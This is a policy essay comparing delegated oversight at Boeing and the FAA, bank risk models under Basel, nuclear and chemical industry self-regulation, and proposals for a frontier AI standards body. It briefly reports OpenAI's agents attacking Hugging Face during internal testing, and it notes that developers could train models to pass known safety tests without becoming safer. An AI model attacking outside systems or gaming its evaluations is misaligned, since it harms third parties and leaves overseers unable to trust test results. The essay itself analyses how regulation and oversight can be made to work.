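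Boeing had evidence that pilots might struggle with MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

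In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing's chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

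In 2015, one of the representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about faulty readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted the concerns and the FAA did not hear of them. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

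### Was the FAA captured?

In a report written by its Democratic staff, the House committee blamed the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. The staff had evidence beyond the MCAS episode. FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on a rudder cable in the MAX and on lightning protection in the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. At Boeing, 39% of the authorised representatives who answered a 2016 survey said they had experienced "undue pressure".

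Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly named the software to the FAA and described it as new. The FAA classifies MCAS as technically part of speed trim. But in a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

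In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general put more weight on weak procedures. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also concluded that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. Staff of the Republican-chaired Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the simulator tests that the FAA ran after the crashes to decide whether the MAX could fly again. Criticism of the arrangement came from both parties.

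Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the lightning and rudder decisions are better evidence of capture than MCAS. In those decisions, FAA managers sided with the company over FAA experts who had objected on safety grounds, although the managers may have had technical reasons. With MCAS, the FAA made bad decisions mostly because it did not know what Boeing knew. An agency that had not been captured could have made the same mistakes if it had relied on the same representatives.

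### The safety record under delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to commercial aviation's strong safety record. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period with more than 10 million flights a year. By 2018, manufacturers were doing most of the certification work, and four of them approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft that year.

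This record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but we can't tell from it whether delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, engines, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved. The American figures leave out the two MAX crashes, which involved American-designed aircraft flown by foreign airlines.

The record may even have made oversight worse. The House committee thought it had led to complacency, and there were earlier signs of trouble. In 2013 the FAA grounded the 787, another aircraft certified under the programme, after its new batteries caught fire. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no sound way of deciding how many staff it needed to supervise the programme. FAA inspectors often recorded paperwork errors instead of problems that could bring down an aircraft.

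### What Congress changed, and the door plug

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and lets the agency penalise managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Such a check on MCAS would probably have revealed the ten-second test if Boeing had answered honestly.

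Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general thought the FAA needed to go beyond the changes it had already made. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations, but the public record still lists two as open. One is to update the FAA's rule on how it certifies new technology in an existing aircraft model, because a gap in that rule allowed MCAS to be certified.

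On 5 January 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel called a door plug blew out. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's factory workers had removed the plug for a repair, replaced it without its four bolts, and kept no record of the removal. The Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. The fault occurred in manufacturing, so the new rules on certifying designs would not have prevented it. But the FAA also relied on Boeing's own records to supervise the factory, so it could not audit the unrecorded removal.

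The FAA grounded the affected aircraft, capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. In late February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law reported that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to protect the employees who acted for the FAA. The panel found that retaliation was still possible, for example through decisions on pay.

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In May 2025 it renewed the company's overall authorisation for three years, and in September it let Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. Officials can now compare the two sets of results, which they could not do when Boeing did all the checks.

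Earlier that September, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company's certification unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had found that the plane did not meet the standards. If the allegation is true, the pressure on Boeing's representatives continued after the reform, although this time the FAA learned about it.

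### How banks came to estimate their own risks

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Capital requirements limit how much a bank can lend for each euro of its owners' money, so bankers often want them lower.

The first Basel agreement of 1988, an international standard for banks, generally required them to hold capital equal to 8% of a loan to a company, or €8 million for a €100 million loan. The requirement was the same however risky the borrower was, which encouraged banks to make riskier loans that paid more interest. The Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, so that safer loans would need less capital. Regulators chose the banks' models because banks had years of detailed records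 on their borrowers.

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a company without collateral and estimates the chance of default at 0.54%. The Basel formula gives the loan a weight of 76%, so the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of €76 million, or about €6.1 million. If the bank's model gave the same borrower a 0.38% chance of default, the weight would fall to 65% and the bank would need only €5.2 million. The lower estimate would free €0.9 million of capital, enough to support about €17 million of similar loans.

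Supervisors examined each model before a bank could use it to set capital. The bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and it had to check the model against actual defaults every year. This was much stronger co-regulation than California's, where no official has to approve a developer's framework.

### The same borrower, two estimates

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the banks' estimates using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach, which based the capital required for a loan on the bank's own estimates. These banks moved their loans to it in groups as supervisors approved the models, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new approach and some that were not.

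The economists used this delay to compare two banks' estimates of the chance that the same company, which had borrowed from both, would default in the next year. One bank's estimate affected its capital and the other's did not. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower. The gap remained when the economists allowed for differences between banks, so it did not arise simply because some banks were more optimistic than others.

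For loans from 2008 to 2012, the default rates that banks estimated to set capital averaged 1.8%, but 2.6% of those borrowers defaulted. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, the banks estimated 2.6% and 2.2% defaulted. Yet the approved models were better at telling which borrowers were more likely to default. A supervisor who checked only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly could have been satisfied with one that greatly underestimated overall risk.

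Behn and colleagues then divided the loans that used the banks' models into four equal groups, from the lowest reported risk to the highest.

| Reported risk | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
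| Third quarter | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the formula had used actual default rates. The economists call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it covers only the part of the loans without collateral. The banks underestimated default risk most for the loans that looked safest, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital. Banks with less spare capital also reported lower risks for the same borrower than better-capitalised banks did.

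An innocent explanation is that each bank lent most to the customers its model was too optimistic about. If five banks assess a company honestly, the most optimistic one can offer the best terms and win the loan, and only its estimate will enter the register. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they reported as lower, which suggests they knew the risk was higher than they reported. Interest rates can reflect things other than risk, though, and the economists had these rates for only a small part of the sample. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

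They also do not claim that the banks captured the supervisors. Officials were checking hundreds of models one at a time, could not see the interest rates, and had too few years of data to be sure that a model was wrong. The underestimates came mainly from new loans, which had no earlier estimates, so nobody could notice a sudden drop. Large banks did gain from the reform, increasing their lending by about 9% compared with the banks that kept the old approach. This is consistent with capture, but equally consistent with supervisors who were honest and overwhelmed.

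Behn and colleagues expect that the bias would be smaller if supervisors wrote the models themselves, but they doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would adapt their lending to an official model too. They think simpler rules with less discretion might work better. Their finding is therefore evidence against any detailed measurement that a company can influence and profit from, even if a regulator designed it.

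### JPMorgan's change of model

In January 2012 a group of traders at JPMorgan, the largest American bank, held a huge position in contracts that paid out if companies defaulted. The position had gone over the bank's limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the end of the month the bank switched to a new model, and the estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million. The traders were back under the limit and then increased the position.

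The bank's own investigation later found serious mistakes in the model. Staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look calmer than it was. JPMorgan restored the old model in May, and the position lost more than $6 billion that year. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had told its federal supervisor that it had broken its limits and was about to change the model, and that the supervisor had not followed up.

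JPMorgan's error may have been an honest mistake. But the traders wanted a lower estimate, and the staff checking the model were under pressure to approve it quickly. In those conditions, an error that lowers the estimate is more likely to go uncorrected than one that raises it, because people question results that cause them trouble.

### A floor under the banks' estimates

In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators that writes the international standard, limited how much banks could reduce their capital requirements by using their own models. Under its output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the figure under the standard approach, which uses weights that regulators set.

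Suppose the earlier loan of €100 million were a bank's only business. The standard approach requires €8 million of capital, so the floor is €5.8 million. A bank whose model gave €5.2 million would have to hold €0.6 million more, which is still less than the €6.1 million required under the more cautious estimate. If the bank's model put the loan in the safest-looking group and gave €1.9 million, the floor would triple the requirement. The floor thus limits the worst underestimates but doesn't fully correct smaller ones. The main argument against it is that it also raises the requirement for a bank whose loans really are that safe.

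Behn and colleagues noted that bank lobby groups were resisting these reforms. The EU began phasing in the floor in January 2025 at 50%, and it is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. At this year's level of 55%, the floor on the example loan is €4.4 million, so it does not affect the bank that calculated €5.2 million. It is too early to tell whether the floor makes banks safer.

Supervisors acted sooner by inspecting banks' models more closely. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. By the time it finished in 2021, its decisions had raised risk-weighted assets under the examined models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Closer supervision can correct a company's estimates, but this review took four years and a large team, even in a field where defaults are easy to count.

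### What carries over to AI developers

Boeing and the banks each supplied a judgement that determined their own regulatory burden. Boeing described MCAS as part of an old system, which helped it avoid closer examination and more pilot training. AI developers make similar judgements when they rate a model's dangerous abilities, because a higher rating requires more safeguards, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If developers respond as the German banks did, the errors will be largest where a slightly lower rating saves the most money. Officials should therefore examine most closely the models that a developer places just below a threshold.

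Boeing's representatives legally acted for the FAA, yet several kept what they knew inside the company. Staff at AI developers have weaker duties to the public. None of them holds a comparable position under the American state laws. California protects certain employees who report dangers but does not require them to report anything. An employee who has doubts about a safety test can raise them with a manager and stop there, as those Boeing representatives did.

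The small number of frontier developers makes some of the regulator's work easier. A bank supervisor had to check hundreds of models one by one, but the EU's AI Office can read every signatory's framework side by side and ask why two developers rate similar models differently. The small number also makes some problems harder to detect, because there is less data. Behn and colleagues had about 238,000 yearly records of loans that used the banks' models, while frontier developers release a few important models a year. A regulator with few companies to oversee can also come to depend on them, as the FAA did on Boeing.

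A greater difficulty is that a developer's risk estimates are harder to check than a bank's. A bank can compare its estimate with the number of borrowers who default within the year. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.05% when it is really 0.5%. Even at the higher figure, a catastrophe would happen on average once in 200 years. After decades without one, officials would still know little more about which estimate was right. They would have to rely on smaller incidents and outside tests. One possible method, based on the alternating weeks at Boeing, is for the developer and an independent team to rate some of the same models without seeing each other's answers.

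Banking regulators could also set a floor quickly because they already had the standard approach to base it on. Similarly, the FAA had published how fast it expected pilots to react, so investigators could see how far Boeing's test pilot had exceeded that time. Governments have no comparable baseline for frontier AI, and most of the thresholds in use come from the developers. A public body would have to write its own standard before regulators could set a percentage floor like the 72.5% used in banking.

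## When has an industry body policed its own members well?

Boeing's representatives and the banks' modellers worked for the companies whose products and risks they were judging. An industry can make this judging more independent by setting up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its members and usually depends on their fees. The organisation's inspectors know the business but do not work for the company they are inspecting.

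The American nuclear industry has a very good safety record, but nobody has shown how much of it is due to the industry's self-regulatory body. The American chemical industry's self-regulation programme did not cut its members' pollution, although it may have cut their accidents. Writers on self-regulation usually count the nuclear case as a success and the chemical case as a failure, but both judgments need some correction.

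### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that meeting government rules was not enough, and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, stayed in place. According to a 1991 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, INPO evaluates plants against broader criteria than the NRC's rules.

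An INPO team visits each plant roughly every two years. It includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, who spend much of the visit watching the plant's employees work. The team then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations. One of them, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two Michigan reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

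The executives also have a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, now more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC's inspectors, argues that Three Mile Island made the operators realise they were insuring each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The utilities' own mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs a plant money even if the public never learns of it.

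INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008). Joseph Rees took the title of the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), from this remark.

INPO can also turn to the regulator. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. Peer pressure alone was not enough at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's recovery plans, and the company's two most senior executives left the following year.

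### What improved, and who deserves the credit

In 1980 a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times per year of operation. By 2000 it did so less than once. Over roughly the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% of their maximum to about 90%. High output measures reliability, not safety, but a plant that breaks down less often also puts its operators in fewer emergencies.

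Rees credits INPO with much of this transformation. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes whatever safety culture the industry had to protest movements, whose members taught themselves to find each plant's faults. In a January 2026 interview with the American Nuclear Society, INPO's Jeff Place gave "the bulk of the credit" to the utilities' own teams and described INPO as one of several organisations that helped.

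Researchers cannot easily separate these causes because nearly every operator joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no group of similar non-member plants for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* notes the same problem in other concentrated industries.

In 1996 the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. If POGO was right, something besides official inspection was probably keeping standards up. But the NRC's power to close a plant could matter even if it did not inspect every repair. King and Lenox report that Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", so his account of INPO's success includes a strong public regulator.

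### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and left deposits of boric acid that corroded the steel. The hole did not cause an accident, but one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment had nearly failed, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. GAO called the incident the most serious safety issue for the industry since Three Mile Island.

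Both INPO and the NRC missed the damage. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the wider industry and the agency had all failed to adequately review relevant operating experience. Collecting and sharing that experience is one of INPO's main jobs. In INPO's favour, the plant found the damage before anyone was hurt, and American reactors have not had another meltdown.

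Outsiders cannot judge how badly INPO failed at Davis-Besse because it does not publish its evaluations. A consumer group had earlier sued for safety reports that INPO gave the NRC in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, partly because companies might stop volunteering such information if the government released it. This is the main argument for INPO's secrecy, since a plant manager will admit more to a visiting engineer than to a journalist. The NRC still inspects the same plants and publishes its findings.

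Secrecy also leaves the public dependent on INPO's account of itself. The US government's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the NRC published in May 2026, includes a section that INPO wrote about the industry's safety work.

### The chemical industry's promise

On 3 December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Investors, insurers and neighbours of chemical plants became more suspicious of the whole industry. Barnett and King measured the effect on investors by following the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations after 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000. An average accident at one company reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business within five days, by about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% afterwards.

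In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency planning to pollution. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but not to achieve particular results, so Alder, the invented AI developer with vague commitments, could easily have complied. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

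Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member for persistent breaches but had expelled no one when King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited the penalties that rivals could impose on one another.

### Did members pollute less?

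King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared every plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

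Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved more slowly than comparable non-members, by about a twentieth of the typical spread between companies each year. After 1990 the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the members' rate rose by about two. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

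A stricter comparison of each company before and after it joined or left the programme found no significant effect. Few companies changed status after 1990, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it did not make them better.

Companies choose whether to join, so comparing members with non-members can confuse a programme's effect with the kind of company that joins. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, local political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join,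 which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though that plant had faced no such pressure.

The study found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the gap equalled roughly four years of reductions. The method assumes that a company such as Dow does not apply what it learns at a plant in one state to its plants in another. Companies often do, so the exact figure is less certain than the finding of no benefit, which two teams reached using different methods.

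The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. The estimate dropped to 0.66 per 100 plants when they matched members with similar non-members. Both methods found a benefit, and even the smaller reduction would save about $180 million a year.

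Barnett and King's share price data suggest why members might have worked harder on accidents than on emissions. An explosion at one company made investors nervous about the others, while routine pollution seldom made national news. This explanation is an inference that neither team tested.

After Responsible Care began, accidents at member companies did much less harm to the share prices of other companies in the industry. Barnett and King think the programme achieved this mainly through better communication, such as plant tours and quick responses after an accident. Companies outside the programme benefited as much as members did. An industry body that successfully reassures the public therefore removes part of the pressure that made its members cooperate.

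### Whether outside certification helped

In 2002 the association announced that every member would need certification from independent auditors, a requirement that took effect in 2005. The auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says the industry responded constructively to the research after some initial resistance, and that newer work seems to show a benefit. But the study he cites on members' environmental management appeared in 2005, too early to have measured the effects of certification.

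Two later studies compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Accidents are rare, so the second study might have missed a small improvement.

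The content of the audits probably explains much of this. Auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals but did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with excellent procedures could still have modest goals.

Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned visits from federal workplace safety inspectors, and possibly more lenient ones. If members had fewer accidents, sending inspectors elsewhere was sensible. But the inspectors may have taken membership as a sign of safety when it at first required only self-assessment. This treatment would be a form of corrosive capture, in Carpenter and Moss's terms, if the companies had sought it and it had harmed the public, but the study establishes neither.

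In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's lobby group, proposed that operators could assess themselves in place of one type of Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineering inspection (Thomas, 2018, *Summary of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting on November 1, 2018*). As a private body's reputation improves, it becomes easier to argue for less public inspection, even when public inspection helped the body earn that reputation.

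### Would the same conditions hold for AI developers?

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who understand the business but do not share the members' interests. The two industries also differed in how much and for how long one member's accident hurt the others.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies before 2005 | Frontier AI developers |
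|---|---|---|---|
| One member's accident hurts the others | Yes, through shared liability and tighter rules | Yes after Bhopal, but much less from 1990 | Sometimes, and rivals may gain |
| A member that falls short faces real penalties | Lower standing among peers, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Expulsion in theory | No industry body has comparable powers |
| Outsiders check the work | Teams from INPO and other operators | None required | Required under the EU's Code with exceptions, largely the developer's choice in California |
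| A public regulator stands behind the body | It can close a plant | It enforced general laws, not the codes | The EU can withdraw a model, while California can seek penalties |

Shared damage is the hardest of these to predict for AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI. Customers who lose confidence in one developer can also move to another within a day, so an accident may help its competitors. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could not gain customers from each other's accidents.

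A company's failure can also hurt its rivals. Barnett and King cite research finding that a drug recall by one company reduced the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%, and that recalls by Ford or Chrysler hurt General Motors more than the company recalling its cars. A frightening enough AI accident could likewise lead legislators to restrict every developer. The effect would be strongest if the public could not tell careful developers from careless ones. Publishing detailed safety results would help the public tell them apart, which would reward careful developers but weaken their reason to police the others.

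Governments can make companies share the cost of one another's accidents without waiting for a disaster, as Congress did with the nuclear industry in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. A similar liability pool for frontier developers would give each a direct financial interest in the others' safeguards. But it could also make a careless developer's rivals pay for its mistakes, so premiums would have to reflect each company's record.

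One advantage developers have over the chemical companies is that they are few enough for their chief executives to meet easily and compare safety grades. INPO had 27 members in 2007, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, while the chemical association had about 180. But developers compete much more directly than nuclear utilities did, and the subscribers' lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down suggests that courts may examine what they agree at such meetings.

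To penalize its members, a group of AI developers would need some source of authority outside itself. FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, can fine its members or bar them from the business, but it has the backing of Congress and a federal regulator. A group of AI developers could expel a member, but that would matter only if membership provided something developers needed, such as insurance or access to government contracts.

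Outside checking would also have to go beyond paperwork. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer had a safety framework and that the developer reviewed it every year would be doing roughly what Responsible Care's auditors did. A team modelled on INPO's would spend days inside the company, repeat some of its tests for dangerous abilities and watch how staff handled the results. Engineers from rival developers would be best qualified for this work, but they would see trade secrets, so the team would probably need staff who had left the industry.

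INPO's threat to go to the regulator is effective because the NRC can close a plant. An AI industry body could make a similar threat in Europe, but a much weaker one in California, where a developer can comply with SB 53 by keeping a weak promise.

Regulators would also need a way to tell whether the body was working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because a federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a public register of serious incidents and failed safety tests that covers every frontier developer and uses the same definitions for all.

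## Would a standards body run by AI companies be independent?

A standards body funded by an industry can still be independent if someone outside the industry can overrule it and its members cannot leave freely. FINRA, the stockbrokers' private regulator, meets both conditions. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own body without a government supervisor, and nothing made public so far suggests that it would meet either condition.

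### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that the US set up the body as a partnership between government and industry, under federal supervision. Most of the money would probably come from industry, because the body would need world-class researchers and enough computing power to test large models. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The independent members would hold a majority, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

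The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a developer from any country would become a "Frontier Lab" if its model passed a threshold on them. Startups and academics with weaker models would be exempt. Hassabis told Axios that the title would be a "prestige kind of asset" and would encourage companies to take part. But a developer would earn the title by building a capable model, so it could ignore the body's advice and keep the prestige.

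At first, the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers and update them perhaps every quarter. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Later, the body would write the tests on its own and keep them secret. Hassabis wants this change because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to give reassuring answers without making it safer. He gives no date for the change, and until then the companies would help write the tests for their own models.

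At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. That would satisfy the EU Code's 20 business days only if a developer submitted its model near the start of the window. The review would also come too late for dangers that arise during internal testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the US. Hassabis does not say who would decide when they had. If the body's board decided, developers on the board could delay the decision, and if Congress decided, the voluntary stage might last for years.

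### How the plan lost its federal supervisor

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. The White House was already considering a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

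The developers had a commercial reason to like the idea. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of US export controls, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. A permanent body would have treated them more predictably and given them and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting the standards.

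Other technology companies then opposed the plan. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against a standards body. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposed it publicly, and a draft executive order stalled, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

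The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The three had first asked for a supervised body, which makes it harder to accuse them of creating their own to escape supervision. This history is stronger evidence against the companies that objected. If the anonymous accounts are right, two executives helped persuade the government not to supervise their industry. That would be industry action in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but it would not by itself prove capture.

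### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By early December, no launch, chief executive, member list or set of powers had become public.

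The organisers had discussed several well-known people for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. A chair from outside the industry would help the body's reputation. Christiano has experience of government testing, but as an adviser he would be helping to set standards for OpenAI, which the foundation controls.

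李 lists four planned tasks for the authority: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, certifying auditors, and specifying how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task could be valuable. When OpenAI's promise about GPT-5.3-Codex turned out to be ambiguous, OpenAI interpreted it alone. A shared body could publish one interpretation for all developers, although rivals with similar promises might prefer a lenient one.

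The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted additional tests. These could improve scrutiny or give developers a more favorable result to cite.

Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could include them if their models reached its threshold. Critics inside the industry worry that the threshold could become a barrier to entry. Leaving Meta out for now reduces that danger, but it also exempts one of the largest developers from the scheme's obligations.

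The three companies already belong to a similar organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, but xAI has not. The Forum funds safety research, shares information about risks and publishes good practice, but it cannot order a member to do anything. The new authority is supposed to go further by taking part in testing and assessment. One person who worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding one. It is unclear whether the authority would replace the Forum or work beside it.

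### How FINRA gets its power

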